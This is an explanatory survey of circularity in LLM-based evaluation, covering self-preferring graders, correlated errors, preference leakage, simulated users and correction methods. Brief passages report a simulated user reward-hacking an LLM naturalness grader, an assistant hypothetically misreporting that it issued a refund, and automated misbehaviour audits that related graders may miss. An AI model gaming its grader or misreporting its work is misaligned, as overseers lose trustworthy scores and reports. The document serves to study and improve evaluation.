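| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
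| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Every grader ranked its own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. Scores alone can hide this bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, probably because it marks strictly in general, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Ansari and colleagues therefore treat rank bias as the main measure.

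Rank bias is also limited because no answer can rank above first or below last. Claude Opus 5's win rate implies that it gave its own answers an average rank of 1.04, while the outside graders gave them about 2.0. If it had always ranked itself first, its bias would have been only about 1.0, so its 0.97 is nearly the maximum possible.

The Qwen results are weaker evidence of self-preference than they look. Ansari and colleagues point out that both Qwen models favoured their own answers, which were the worst in the group. A grader that ranks partly at random would also tend to move such answers up, because there is more room above them than below. If Qwen 3.8 27B had placed its own answer at random in one case out of eight and otherwise agreed with the other graders, it would have had about the same bias. Randomness can't explain the OpenAI results. The outside graders placed GPT-5.6 Sol's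 answers at about 4.7, near the middle of the list, so even a completely random ranking would have given it a bias of only about 0.2.

The bias also seems to extend to sibling models. When the researchers averaged the ranks from both models in a family, the family's answers still came out 1.27 places higher than in the other families' rankings. Ansari and colleagues say this result can't distinguish a preference for the family from a preference for the exact model, because the average includes ranks from the model that wrote the answer. But if only that model had favoured the answer, averaging in an unbiased sibling would have roughly halved the effect. The effect didn't fall that far, so the sibling probably favoured the answer almost as much.

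### Conversations, criteria and other influences

In the patient conversations, rank bias was about half as large. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places across the different lengths of conversation the graders received, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The win rate is a poor measure of bias because it also depends on the quality of the models' work, which changed with conversation length. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate against the others fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias fell much less, from 0.62 to 0.41. An evaluator who used only the win rate would have concluded that the model had stopped favouring itself.

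Removing the scoring criteria made little difference to the average rank bias for single answers, which was 1.26 without them and 1.22 in the main test. The rankings with and without the criteria agreed on the better of two answers 91.5% of the time, so removing the criteria mostly reordered answers of similar quality. The medical specialty had no clear effect either.

An answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though the extra text may also have contained useful detail. Length doesn't explain the rank bias, since every grader was given the same answers.

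The study shows that graders rank their own answers higher than other models rank them, but it doesn't yet show which ranking is closer to good medicine, because the doctors' blinded review is incomplete. Each model also answered each question only once, and each grader judged each answer only once per condition.

### Showing the grader who wrote the answer

In the medical study, hiding the authors' names had almost no effect on the bias. Average rank bias was 1.15 with names visible and 1.24 on the same questions without them. The bias must therefore come mostly from the answers, perhaps from their style, format or way of reasoning.

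In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove style altogether by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing new text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

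Seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other graders also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they excluded two graders that gave almost everything the same scores. A different analysis of all ten graders also found no significant self-preference.

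The researchers then paired selections that a grader had scored about equally, and labelled each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score by 0.43 points relative to labelling it as another model's, while the true author made no difference. Six of the ten graders both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for work labelled as its own.

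The effect was smaller when the graders rated research proposals, at 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Labelling a proposal as the grader's own raised its score for novelty and lowered its score for feasibility.

These results may conflict less with the medical study than they seem to. A grader may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical graders also compared eight answers side by side, while Chae and colleagues' graders rated one selection at a time. Hiding names isn't enough to prevent self-preference, but telling a grader that it wrote the answer can also bias its grade.

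### When the grader's own answer really is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and outside graders can help test this. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers a 99.4% win rate. Outside graders' average ranks imply that they placed those answers above about 86% of competing answers, so the win rate mostly reflects answers that other graders also considered good. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an 89.5% win rate, but by the same estimate outside graders placed them above only about 48% of competing answers, which gives little support for its higher figure.

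Unrelated graders can share a preference that people don't have, such as one for long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, therefore includes human labels. It measures how much more often a grader prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated graders. If people prefer the model's answers in 50% of comparisons, unrelated graders in 57% and the related grader in 62%, the related grader's excess is 12 points. Seven of those points come from a preference that graders share, which leaves five points of self-preference.

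Questions with known answers provide the clearest test. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, general-knowledge and programming problems, and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. On maths, when Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer, it was right to do so 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

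Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a grader's answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 such pairs. It picks its own answer in 94 of those pairs and in three of the four where it is wrong. About 97% of its choices in its own favour are correct, but it misses three of the four cases where the other model beat it. A test of whether a new model has overtaken the grader depends on those cases.

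A grader that chooses its own wrong answer still may not be favouring itself. If it can't solve the problem, it may pick between the two answers at random, in which case it will choose its own half the time. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer unchanged (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*).

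```
self-preference  =  P(grader chooses its own wrong answer)
                  − P(grader chooses another model's wrong answer)
```

They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the subtraction removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have shown. Some graders still had a clear bias. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction.

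The effect reversed on the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary less often than it chose another model's inferior summary. This result isn't conclusive, because GPT-5, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, decided which summaries were inferior.

So the original evidence for self-preference was weaker than it seemed, and the effect is smaller when measured carefully and varies between models. This is only partly reassuring for someone who relies on a grader, because approving a wrong answer makes the score too high whether the grader does so because it wrote the answer or because it can't spot the error.

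### How shared errors raise a score

Suppose a tested model and a grader each answer multiple-choice questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. The grader has no answer key, so it approves an answer if it matches its own. The share of answers it approves is:

```
approved = P(both right) + P(both wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

independent errors:   0.64 + 0.04 × 1/3   =  0.65
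shared errors:        0.75 + 0.15 × 0.80  =  0.87
```

In the first case, the two models' errors are independent, so both are wrong on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2), and they pick the same one of the three wrong options on a third of those. In the second case, both are wrong on 15% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 80% of those.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model's true accuracy | 80% | 80% |
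| Answers the grader approves | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers the grader approves | 7% | 60% |
| Right answers the grader rejects | 20% | 6% |

The tested model's score is 22 points higher in the second case, although the model is no better and the grader is no more accurate. The grader's disagreements with the model make the score too low in the first case, and the mistakes they share make it too high in the second.

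When a model shares a grader's errors, the grader can score it above a model that makes no errors. This grader would reject the correct answer to every question it got wrong itself, so a model that got every question right would score only 80%, while the model that shares the grader's errors scores 87%.

### How alike models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors in more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

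With 60% agreement instead of 80%, the grader in the example would approve 84% of answers, including 45% of the wrong ones. The example's 80% is high for an average pair, but some pairs agree much more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

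Models from the same company made more similar errors, but on the four-option questions accuracy mattered more than a shared company. A shared company added about two percentage points to the agreement rate, while having two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. Choosing a strong grader from another company may therefore reduce shared errors less than a developer would hope.

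Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others, as in the worked example. Each grader scored less accurate models too high, especially those from the same company, and more accurate models too low.

Most graders judge whether an answer is right without first writing their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that shared errors also affect these graders' marks. Nine graders, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

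Goel and colleagues measure similarity by comparing how often two models give the same answer with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

In the worked example, chance agreement is 0.653. κ is 0 for the grader with independent errors and (0.87 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.63, for the one with shared errors. The published measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it can detect when two models nearly agree.

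Models more similar to the grader tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate graders. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader, and still statistically significant. They note that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to the grader without also changing its abilities.

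In a separate comparison of 130 models, errors became more alike as models improved, even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading graders from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between graders from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading grader and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Shared errors also limit how much information a panel can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders provided about as much information as two independent ones.

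### Testing whether two models are independent

Two models can fail the same questions because those questions are hard. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that accounts for difficulty. They estimate how hard a question is from how many other models get it wrong, and then estimate each model's chance of failing at that level of difficulty. If the models are independent, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual chances.

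```
shared-failure index  =  average over questions of
                         easiness × (both failed − pᵢ × pⱼ)
```

"Both failed" is 1 if both models fail the question and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ and pⱼ are their chances of failing it. If each model fails 10% of easy questions and their errors are independent, they should fail together on about 1% of them. Failing together on 6% suggests that they share a weakness. On questions that each fails 70% of the time, independent errors would produce joint failures on 49%. The index therefore gives more weight to easy questions.

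A second index measures whether the models choose the same wrong option when both fail, allowing for the fact that some wrong options tempt every model. Suppose a question has three wrong options. If other models that fail choose them equally often, two independent models that both fail would match a third of the time. If 80% of the failing models choose one option and 10% choose each of the others, the two would match 66% of the time. The index's formula gives a match in the first case about five times as much weight as a match in the second.

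For each index, the researchers simulate many sets of results in which the models are independent. They count a pair of models as dependent if its actual value is unusually high compared with the simulated values.

Kuai and colleagues calculated the indices for 18 models on biology and psychology questions. They then had three of the models grade answers to law and business questions. The more dependent a grader and a tested model were, the less reliable the grader's approvals of that model tended to be. This unreliability had a correlation of 0.51 with the index for shared failures and 0.52 with the index for matching wrong options. On a set of maths problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. A plain correlation of the models' answers barely predicted how reliable the approvals were.

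The maths result for shared failures depends on how much extra weight easy questions get. It was statistically significant with the main setting but clearly weaker with every other setting.

Another problem is that reliability is measured as the share of a grader's approvals that are correct. This share is lower for weak models even if the grader treats every model the same. For example, if a grader approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 98% of its approvals would be correct for a model with 90% accuracy, but only 82% for a model with 50% accuracy. Some of the association could therefore come from differences in accuracy. The indices detect shared errors well, but are weaker evidence of how much those errors bias a grader.

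### Preferences inherited through training data

A tested model can also resemble the grader because it learned from the grader's writing. Many developers train models on text from a stronger model, and that model may later grade the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as the teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The teachers then compared the trained models' answers to new questions.

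The leakage score compares the verdicts of two teachers, i and j. Let wᵢᵢ be the win rate that teacher i gives its own student, and wᵢⱼ the win rate that teacher j gives the same student.

```
mᵢ             =  (wᵢᵢ + wᵢⱼ) / 2
leakage score  =  average of (wᵢᵢ − mᵢ)/mᵢ and (wⱼⱼ − mⱼ)/mⱼ
```

If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 38%, the score is 24%. Li and colleagues found scores of 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Gemini and Llama, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score of zero doesn't prove that the graders are fair, because two teachers with the same preferences would also get zero.

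The GPT-4o and Gemini pair also served to test more distant relationships.

| Relationship between the grader and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the grader's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The second row is the most troubling for an evaluator because the bias remains almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model, and a developer may not know which model taught the one that wrote the training data. The score also rose steadily with the share of a teacher's text in the training data, and no share was small enough to be safe.

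The score also depends on how the student learns. It was 5.2% when the student first trained on human-written answers and then learned only from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers. There was no leakage when the student instead had four of the teacher's answers in its prompt.

The teachers couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, so recognition doesn't explain the bias, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove traces of style while keeping the meaning, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost the same effect. For the Llama and Gemini pair, most of the bias remained.

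Li and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers in which one came from a student, meaning a model trained on GPT-4's text, and compared its choices with human ones. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 favoured its students simply because their answers were better.

A grader may be related to both the tested model and the source of that model's training data, so an evaluator has to check for each relationship separately. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental-hygiene coach, includes graders from the tested model's family, graders from the family that produced its training data, and one neutral grader.

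A grader's preferences can pass to a student model that never reads the grader's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader that prefers one animal, such as the elephant, scores lists of invented words or numbers that the student writes. The student trains only on those scores, and its preferences move towards the grader's animal. A developer who checked only where the training text came from would miss the grader's influence.

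## Where circular evaluation arises in the loop and how to limit it

An evaluation is circular when its verdict rests on the same model or the same biases as the output it judges. This is easiest to spot when a model grades its own answers. It can also happen when the tested model, or a closely related one, writes the test cases, plays the user, decides when the user is satisfied or writes the marking rules, because the tested model's own assumptions then become part of its test.

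### Who does each job

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which language models do nearly all of this work. The benchmark tests whether assistants support or harm people's wellbeing, for example whether an assistant helps a student think through an essay or just writes it. It has 809 criteria and 48,540 conversations with ten models, including two Claude models and two GPT-5.6 models.

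| Job | Who does it | How a bias could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the criteria | Claude Opus 5, with human review | No criterion covers a problem the model overlooks |
| Writing the scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | The situations may be ones that its family handles well |
| Playing the user | Claude Sonnet 5 | The user may respond better to a familiar style |
| Ending the conversation | Claude Sonnet 5, or a six-turn limit | An early ending can hide a later failure |
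| Writing rules for unclear cases | Claude Sonnet 5 | The rules may excuse what the model itself would do |
| Grading | GPT-5.6 Luna | The grader may share the tested model's errors |
| Checking the grader | People, on a sample | The sample may miss errors that affect only some models |

Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are also among the tested models. The Claude and GPT models took the top four places for helpful behaviour, scoring 71.5% to 75.1%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 70.5%. They may simply be better, and Grok beat both Claude models at avoiding harmful behaviour. To find out whether they are better, someone would have to rerun the test with models from other families writing, playing the user and grading.

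The grader isn't told whether the behaviour it is looking for is good or bad, and an ordinary program turns its answer into a pass or a fail. This makes it harder for the grader to favour a model, but it doesn't help if the grader and the tested model misread the same situation.

A faulty rule can also affect every tested model at once. On seven criteria about intruding on a user's planning, all ten models failed every conversation, 420 in total. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the rules and verdicts need another audit before anyone attributes the failures to the models. If all ten had passed every time, the result would probably have seemed less suspicious.

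### Ending on satisfaction is already a grade

A simulated user that ends the conversation when its goal is met has to judge whether the tested model met it. A separate grading step doesn't change much if the model that played the user also does the grading, because it makes nearly the same judgement from nearly the same text.

As with other wrong endings, small error rates add up over a conversation. If an assistant never completes the task and the simulated user has a 3% chance per turn of wrongly judging it complete, about 26% of conversations will end in a false success within ten turns. A grader that always repeats the simulated user's judgement would give this assistant a 26% success rate, while one that judged each conversation once, with independent errors at the same rate, would give it 3%.

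In EYT-Bench, the benchmark for personal conversations, Gong and colleagues require the simulated user, the tested model and the grader to come from different families. Their main experiment breaks this rule, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is the simulated user, the grader and one of the 17 tested models.

The simulated user also supplies the correct answers for part of the benchmark. With each message, it records its hidden intention, which the tested model has to guess. On the harder of two sets of personas, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also plays the user, correctly guessed only 47.3% of these intentions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro guessed 79.9%. Using one model in both roles may inflate its scores, but evaluators have to measure whether it does.

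Gong and colleagues tried to measure the grader's influence by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro regrade 46 conversations. Average scores for empathy, fit with the persona and human-likeness fell by 11 to 13 points out of 100, but the change was not uniform across models. On one set of personas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's empathy score fell by 61.0 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 9.8, although the two had scored almost the same in the main results. Much of this could be chance, since there were only about four conversations for each combination of model and persona set. Such a small sample also can't support the paper's claim that the change is a general offset that leaves the ranking intact.

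Ratings of whether the user reached their aim fell by only 1.8 points on average, which is some reassurance about the grader. The result is less reassuring about the simulated user, because both graders read conversations that Gemini had helped write, and Gemini had also decided when to end them.

### Checking the grader against people

Zheng and colleagues used Qwen3 235B as both the assistant and the grader in the ARGUS experiments, which tested a simulated user with an explicit agenda. The circularity is limited because the grader scored the simulated user's behaviour, while the assistant's success depended on a check of the final database.

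The overlap is greatest when Qwen3 235B also played the user. Even then, ARGUS scored well above a plain prompt on the shop tasks. A general preference for Qwen's writing can't easily explain this gap, since Qwen wrote the user's messages in both cases. But if Qwen misses a certain kind of mistake when it plays the user, it may also miss it when grading.

Zheng and colleagues report that the scores agree strongly with human judgement and with GPT-5.4, but the human judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what ARGUS was meant to achieve. People also often disagreed with one another about whether the simulated user had followed its if-then instructions, so a grader's agreement with them on that question is weak evidence that the grader is right.

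GPT-5.1 scored the small simulated users during training, and a different model, Qwen3 235B, scored them in the final test. Reinforcement learning raised an 8B model's score in the shop from 83.3% to 85.8%. Because the graders differed, this gain at least didn't come from training the model to score well with the final grader. But the two graders apply similar criteria and might share some errors.

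ImpactBench's most independent check compared its grader with 19 outside experts. The grader agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Several experts judged the same conversations for only four criteria, with nine conversations per criterion, so this figure seems to represent 30 of 36 conversations. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

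A single agreement rate also can't show whether the grader is more lenient towards models related to it. To check this, the evaluator needs separate rates for related and unrelated models, and 36 conversations are far too few to compare them.

### What happens when a model trains against a grader

A grader that works reasonably well in a test can fail when another model is trained to get high scores from it. Gul and colleagues saw this when they trained UserLM-2.0, their simulated user, to sound more like a real person. They compared several ways of rewarding naturalness and kept the rest of the training the same.

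In two versions, a language model judged how natural the conversation was, either by rating it from 1 to 5 or by comparing it with a real one. Two others used a small classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The researchers trained the classifier only once in one version, while in the other they retrained it every 25 steps on real conversations and the simulated user's latest and older attempts.

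A conversation passed the test if at least one of three detectors of simulated text scored it as more likely real than simulated. One of the three was Pangram, a general detector of AI-written text that was not used in the training.

| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that passed | Text that Pangram judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained once | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| Language model, score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 13.1% |
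| Language model, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| No reward for naturalness | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 59.2% |

Rewarding naturalness with a language-model grader made the simulated user less natural than not rewarding it at all. Gul and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit faults in the scoring. With the fixed classifier, the simulated user settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled it. Retraining the classifier stopped such tricks from working as they appeared.

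The result for the retrained classifier could be partly circular, because the other two detectors use the same kind of small model as the classifier in training. But Pangram ranks the five versions in the same order, so circularity is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The 71.8% still overstates the progress. Before reinforcement learning, the simulated user already passed 68.2% of the time. On the strictest detector, which the researchers trained separately for each simulated user, its average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 out of 100, while real people scored 96.4. So the retrained classifier prevented most of the damage that the other rewards caused without it, but it's less clear that it made the simulated user more natural than before.

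A measurement of how well a grader agrees with people can become out of date once a developer trains a model against that grader, so the developer has to measure agreement again after training.

### The feedback loop in search

Search engines can have the same problem when one language model ranks documents and another judges the ranking. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) point out that both models do the same task, which is to predict how relevant a document is to a query. If developers then train the ranker on the judge's labels, it learns to find what the judge considers relevant, and its score rises whether or not people find the results more useful. According to Balog and colleagues, Microsoft already retrains parts of Bing on labels from language models.

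They tested the first part of this loop on two collections of queries with human relevance labels. Alongside rankings by language models, they included rankings built directly from the human labels, some with deliberate errors. The table gives some results for the 43 queries in the 2019 collection. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top.

| Ranking | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
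|---|---|---|
| Built from the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same, with the top and bottom documents swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| By Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| By RankT5, a model trained for ranking | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| By keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

With Gemini's labels, both language-model rankings overtook the one built from human labels. Balog and colleagues conclude that language models are strongly biased towards rankings by other language models.

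The human column is also circular, because the evaluator scores the ranking in the first row with the same labels that produced it, so that ranking must win. People often disagree about relevance, so labels from a second group of people would probably give it a lower score, and would show how much of the reversal is due to the grader. Except for the keyword search, the rankers and graders were all Google models, so the experiment can't separate a preference for related models from a preference for language models in general.

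Familiar wording doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't judge the rewritten ones more relevant. The ranker and the grader may instead share an idea of what counts as relevant, which rewording a document wouldn't remove.

People can also exploit such a grader deliberately. Balog and colleagues describe a search system built to score well with a known automatic grader. It ranked fifth in a competition according to that grader and 28th according to people.

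A simulated user and a grader can form the same kind of loop, because both have to judge whether the assistant has met the user's needs. If a developer trains an assistant on conversations that the simulated user ended as successful, and then grades it with the model that played the user, the score will rise as the assistant learns to satisfy that model.

### Audits that look for bad behaviour

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to look for harmful behaviour in other models. An auditor model gets a short instruction about what to investigate, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Another model grades the transcript for problems such as deception. Anthropic runs similar automated audits on new Claude models before releasing them, using Claude models as both auditor and grader.

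The main danger in this setting is missing a problem. An auditor with the same blind spots as the tested model may never create the situation in which the model misbehaves. If the auditor does create it, a related grader may rate the behaviour as normal.

People who read only the transcripts the grader flagged can find its false alarms but not the problems it missed. To find those, they also need to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Even then, they can't see problems that appear only in situations the auditor never tried. Researchers can test the auditor by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the audit detects it, although this covers only the kinds of misbehaviour they thought of.

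### Is grading by language models circular by construction?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that better graders can't solve the problem. They call it *semantic laundering* when a poorly supported claim gains credibility by passing through a trusted part of a system. In their example, an agent consults a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model. The tool returns "high risk", and the software stores this guess the same way it would store a database result.

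Applied to grading, the argument runs as follows:

1. A claim is justified if observations support it through valid rules of inference.
2. A further step strengthens the justification only if it adds a new observation or a validated rule.
3. A language model's verdict on another model's output is just another generated claim, so it adds neither.
4. If a system treats that verdict as an observation, generated claims are justifying generated claims, which is circular.
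5. A more capable grader produces better claims, but they are still claims, so the circle remains.

Romanchuk and Bondar therefore want software to distinguish between tools that observe the world, tools that compute something from observations, and tools that generate claims. τ-bench's comparison of databases would belong to the first two kinds, and a simulated user's satisfaction and a grader's pass verdict to the third.

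People can measure how often the grader is right. Suppose they label 200 conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts, and 90% of the conversations it passed turn out to be real successes. The labels are new observations, and the 90% figure lets people convert a pass into a probability of success. By the paper's second step, the grader's verdict on a similar conversation then counts as some evidence. Similarly, an imperfect medical test can be useful as long as doctors know its error rates.

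Calibrating the grader can help if the calibration uses outside information. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that it can't, but their proof covers systems that accept a model's verdict as an observation regardless of where it came from. It doesn't cover a system that stores the verdict together with measured error rates.

The third step is also too strong. Suppose two graders are each right 80% of the time and half of all conversations are successes. If their errors are independent and both pass a conversation, the chance that it is a success is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If they always make the same errors, the chance is 80%, the same as with one grader. A second model's verdict can therefore add evidence, depending on how independent its errors are. But nobody can measure that independence without outside labels, so Romanchuk and Bondar are right that models can't establish each other's reliability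 by themselves.

The 90% applies only to conversations like the labelled ones, and it can change with a new tested model, a new kind of task or training against the grader. Human labels can also be wrong in the same way as the grader's. For example, if an assistant falsely reports that it has issued a refund, a person who reads only the transcript will be fooled as easily as a language model, so the evaluator should check the database.

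### Outside checks and separate families

An outside check, such as a database comparison, prevents circular evaluation at the grading stage when the outcome leaves a record. The check is only as reliable as its answer key, and τ-bench's key had errors. If a language model writes both the task and the key, a single misunderstanding can put the same error in both.

An outside check does not remove the simulated user's influence either. An assistant might do better with a simulated user from its own model family because it can interpret that user's requests more easily, and the improvement would appear in the database as real successes.

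Using a different model family for each job reduces these risks. But there are only a few leading families, and most developers have access to fewer than a complete evaluation would need. Models from different families also make many of the same errors, and may have been trained on each other's text.

Evaluators can at least measure the effect by crossing the roles. Let s(A, B) be the score that grader A gives model B. Then:

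```
matching effect = [ s(A, A) − s(A, B) ] − [ s(B, A) − s(B, B) ]
```

Differences in the graders' strictness and the models' quality cancel out, so the result measures only how much more each grader favours its own model than the other grader does.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides data for measuring the matching effect, since its five models all graded one another. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, GPT-5.2 gave itself 8.67 and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 7.91. Claude gave itself 8.52 and gave GPT-5.2 a score of 8.49. GPT-5.2 therefore scored itself 0.76 points above Claude, and Claude scored itself 0.03 points above GPT-5.2, which add up to a matching effect of 0.79 points. The effect is 1.16 points on MindEval, which simulates therapy sessions and uses a scale from 1 to 5.

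The effect combines the biases of both graders, so we can't tell from it which grader is more biased. Some of it could also come from different standards for a good answer rather than self-preference, if each model writes the kind of answer it scores highest. The same calculation works for simulated users if models from two families each play the user for two assistants and a database check provides the scores.

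### Rotating the graders

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted a way to use several graders with less scoring. Some graders are consistently strict and others lenient, and asking the same grader more questions doesn't remove this bias. Having every grader score every answer does, but it requires more scoring. In their method, CyclicJudge, the graders take turns, so each scores an equal share of the answers.

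Suppose there are n questions, K graders and enough money for B verdicts per question. Let a be the variance between a model's answers to the same question, g the variance between graders, and e the remaining noise. Leaving aside the variation between questions, the variance of the final score is:

```
every grader scores each answer:   (K·a + e) / nB
a random grader for each answer:   (a + g + e) / nB
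graders take turns:                (a + e) / nB
```

Having the graders take turns cancels the differences between them and leaves enough money to collect a new answer for every verdict. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, with five graders and five verdicts per question, the three variances are 0.0070, 0.0067 and 0.0044.

The researchers then drew 5,000 random subsets of the MT-Bench data, again with five verdicts per question, and checked how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel of five graders did.

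| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One grader for everything | 51.3% |
| A random grader for each answer | 32.8% |
| Every grader for each answer | 27.2% |
| Graders take turns | 20.0% |

Having several graders take turns costs no more than using one, so it is an easy improvement. On MindEval, all three methods that use several graders ranked the same model first every time, while a single grader ranked a different model first in 20% of the subsets.

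However, Zhu and colleagues compare the methods with the panel's average, which may be wrong. They acknowledge that averaging doesn't remove a bias shared by all the graders. It also doesn't fully remove self-preference when the graders are the tested models, because a fifth of each model's score comes from its own grading.

This affects their own ranking on MT-Bench. The panel puts GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 8.72 to 8.61, but the three graders from other families put Claude slightly ahead, by 8.88 to 8.81. GPT-5.2's lead comes entirely from the scores it gave, and taking turns would only reproduce that lead more reliably. The 0.07-point difference among the outside graders is too small to show that Claude is better, but the panel's scores don't show that GPT-5.2 is better either.

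An evaluator comparing two models should therefore use neither as a grader. If the evaluator excluded only each model's verdict on itself, the two models would have different graders, and one of those graders might be unusually lenient.

### Correcting a score with human labels

If people label a sample of conversations, the evaluator can estimate two error rates and use them to correct the grader's score. *Sensitivity* is the share of real successes that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of real failures that it fails. The corrected success rate is:

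```
corrected = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

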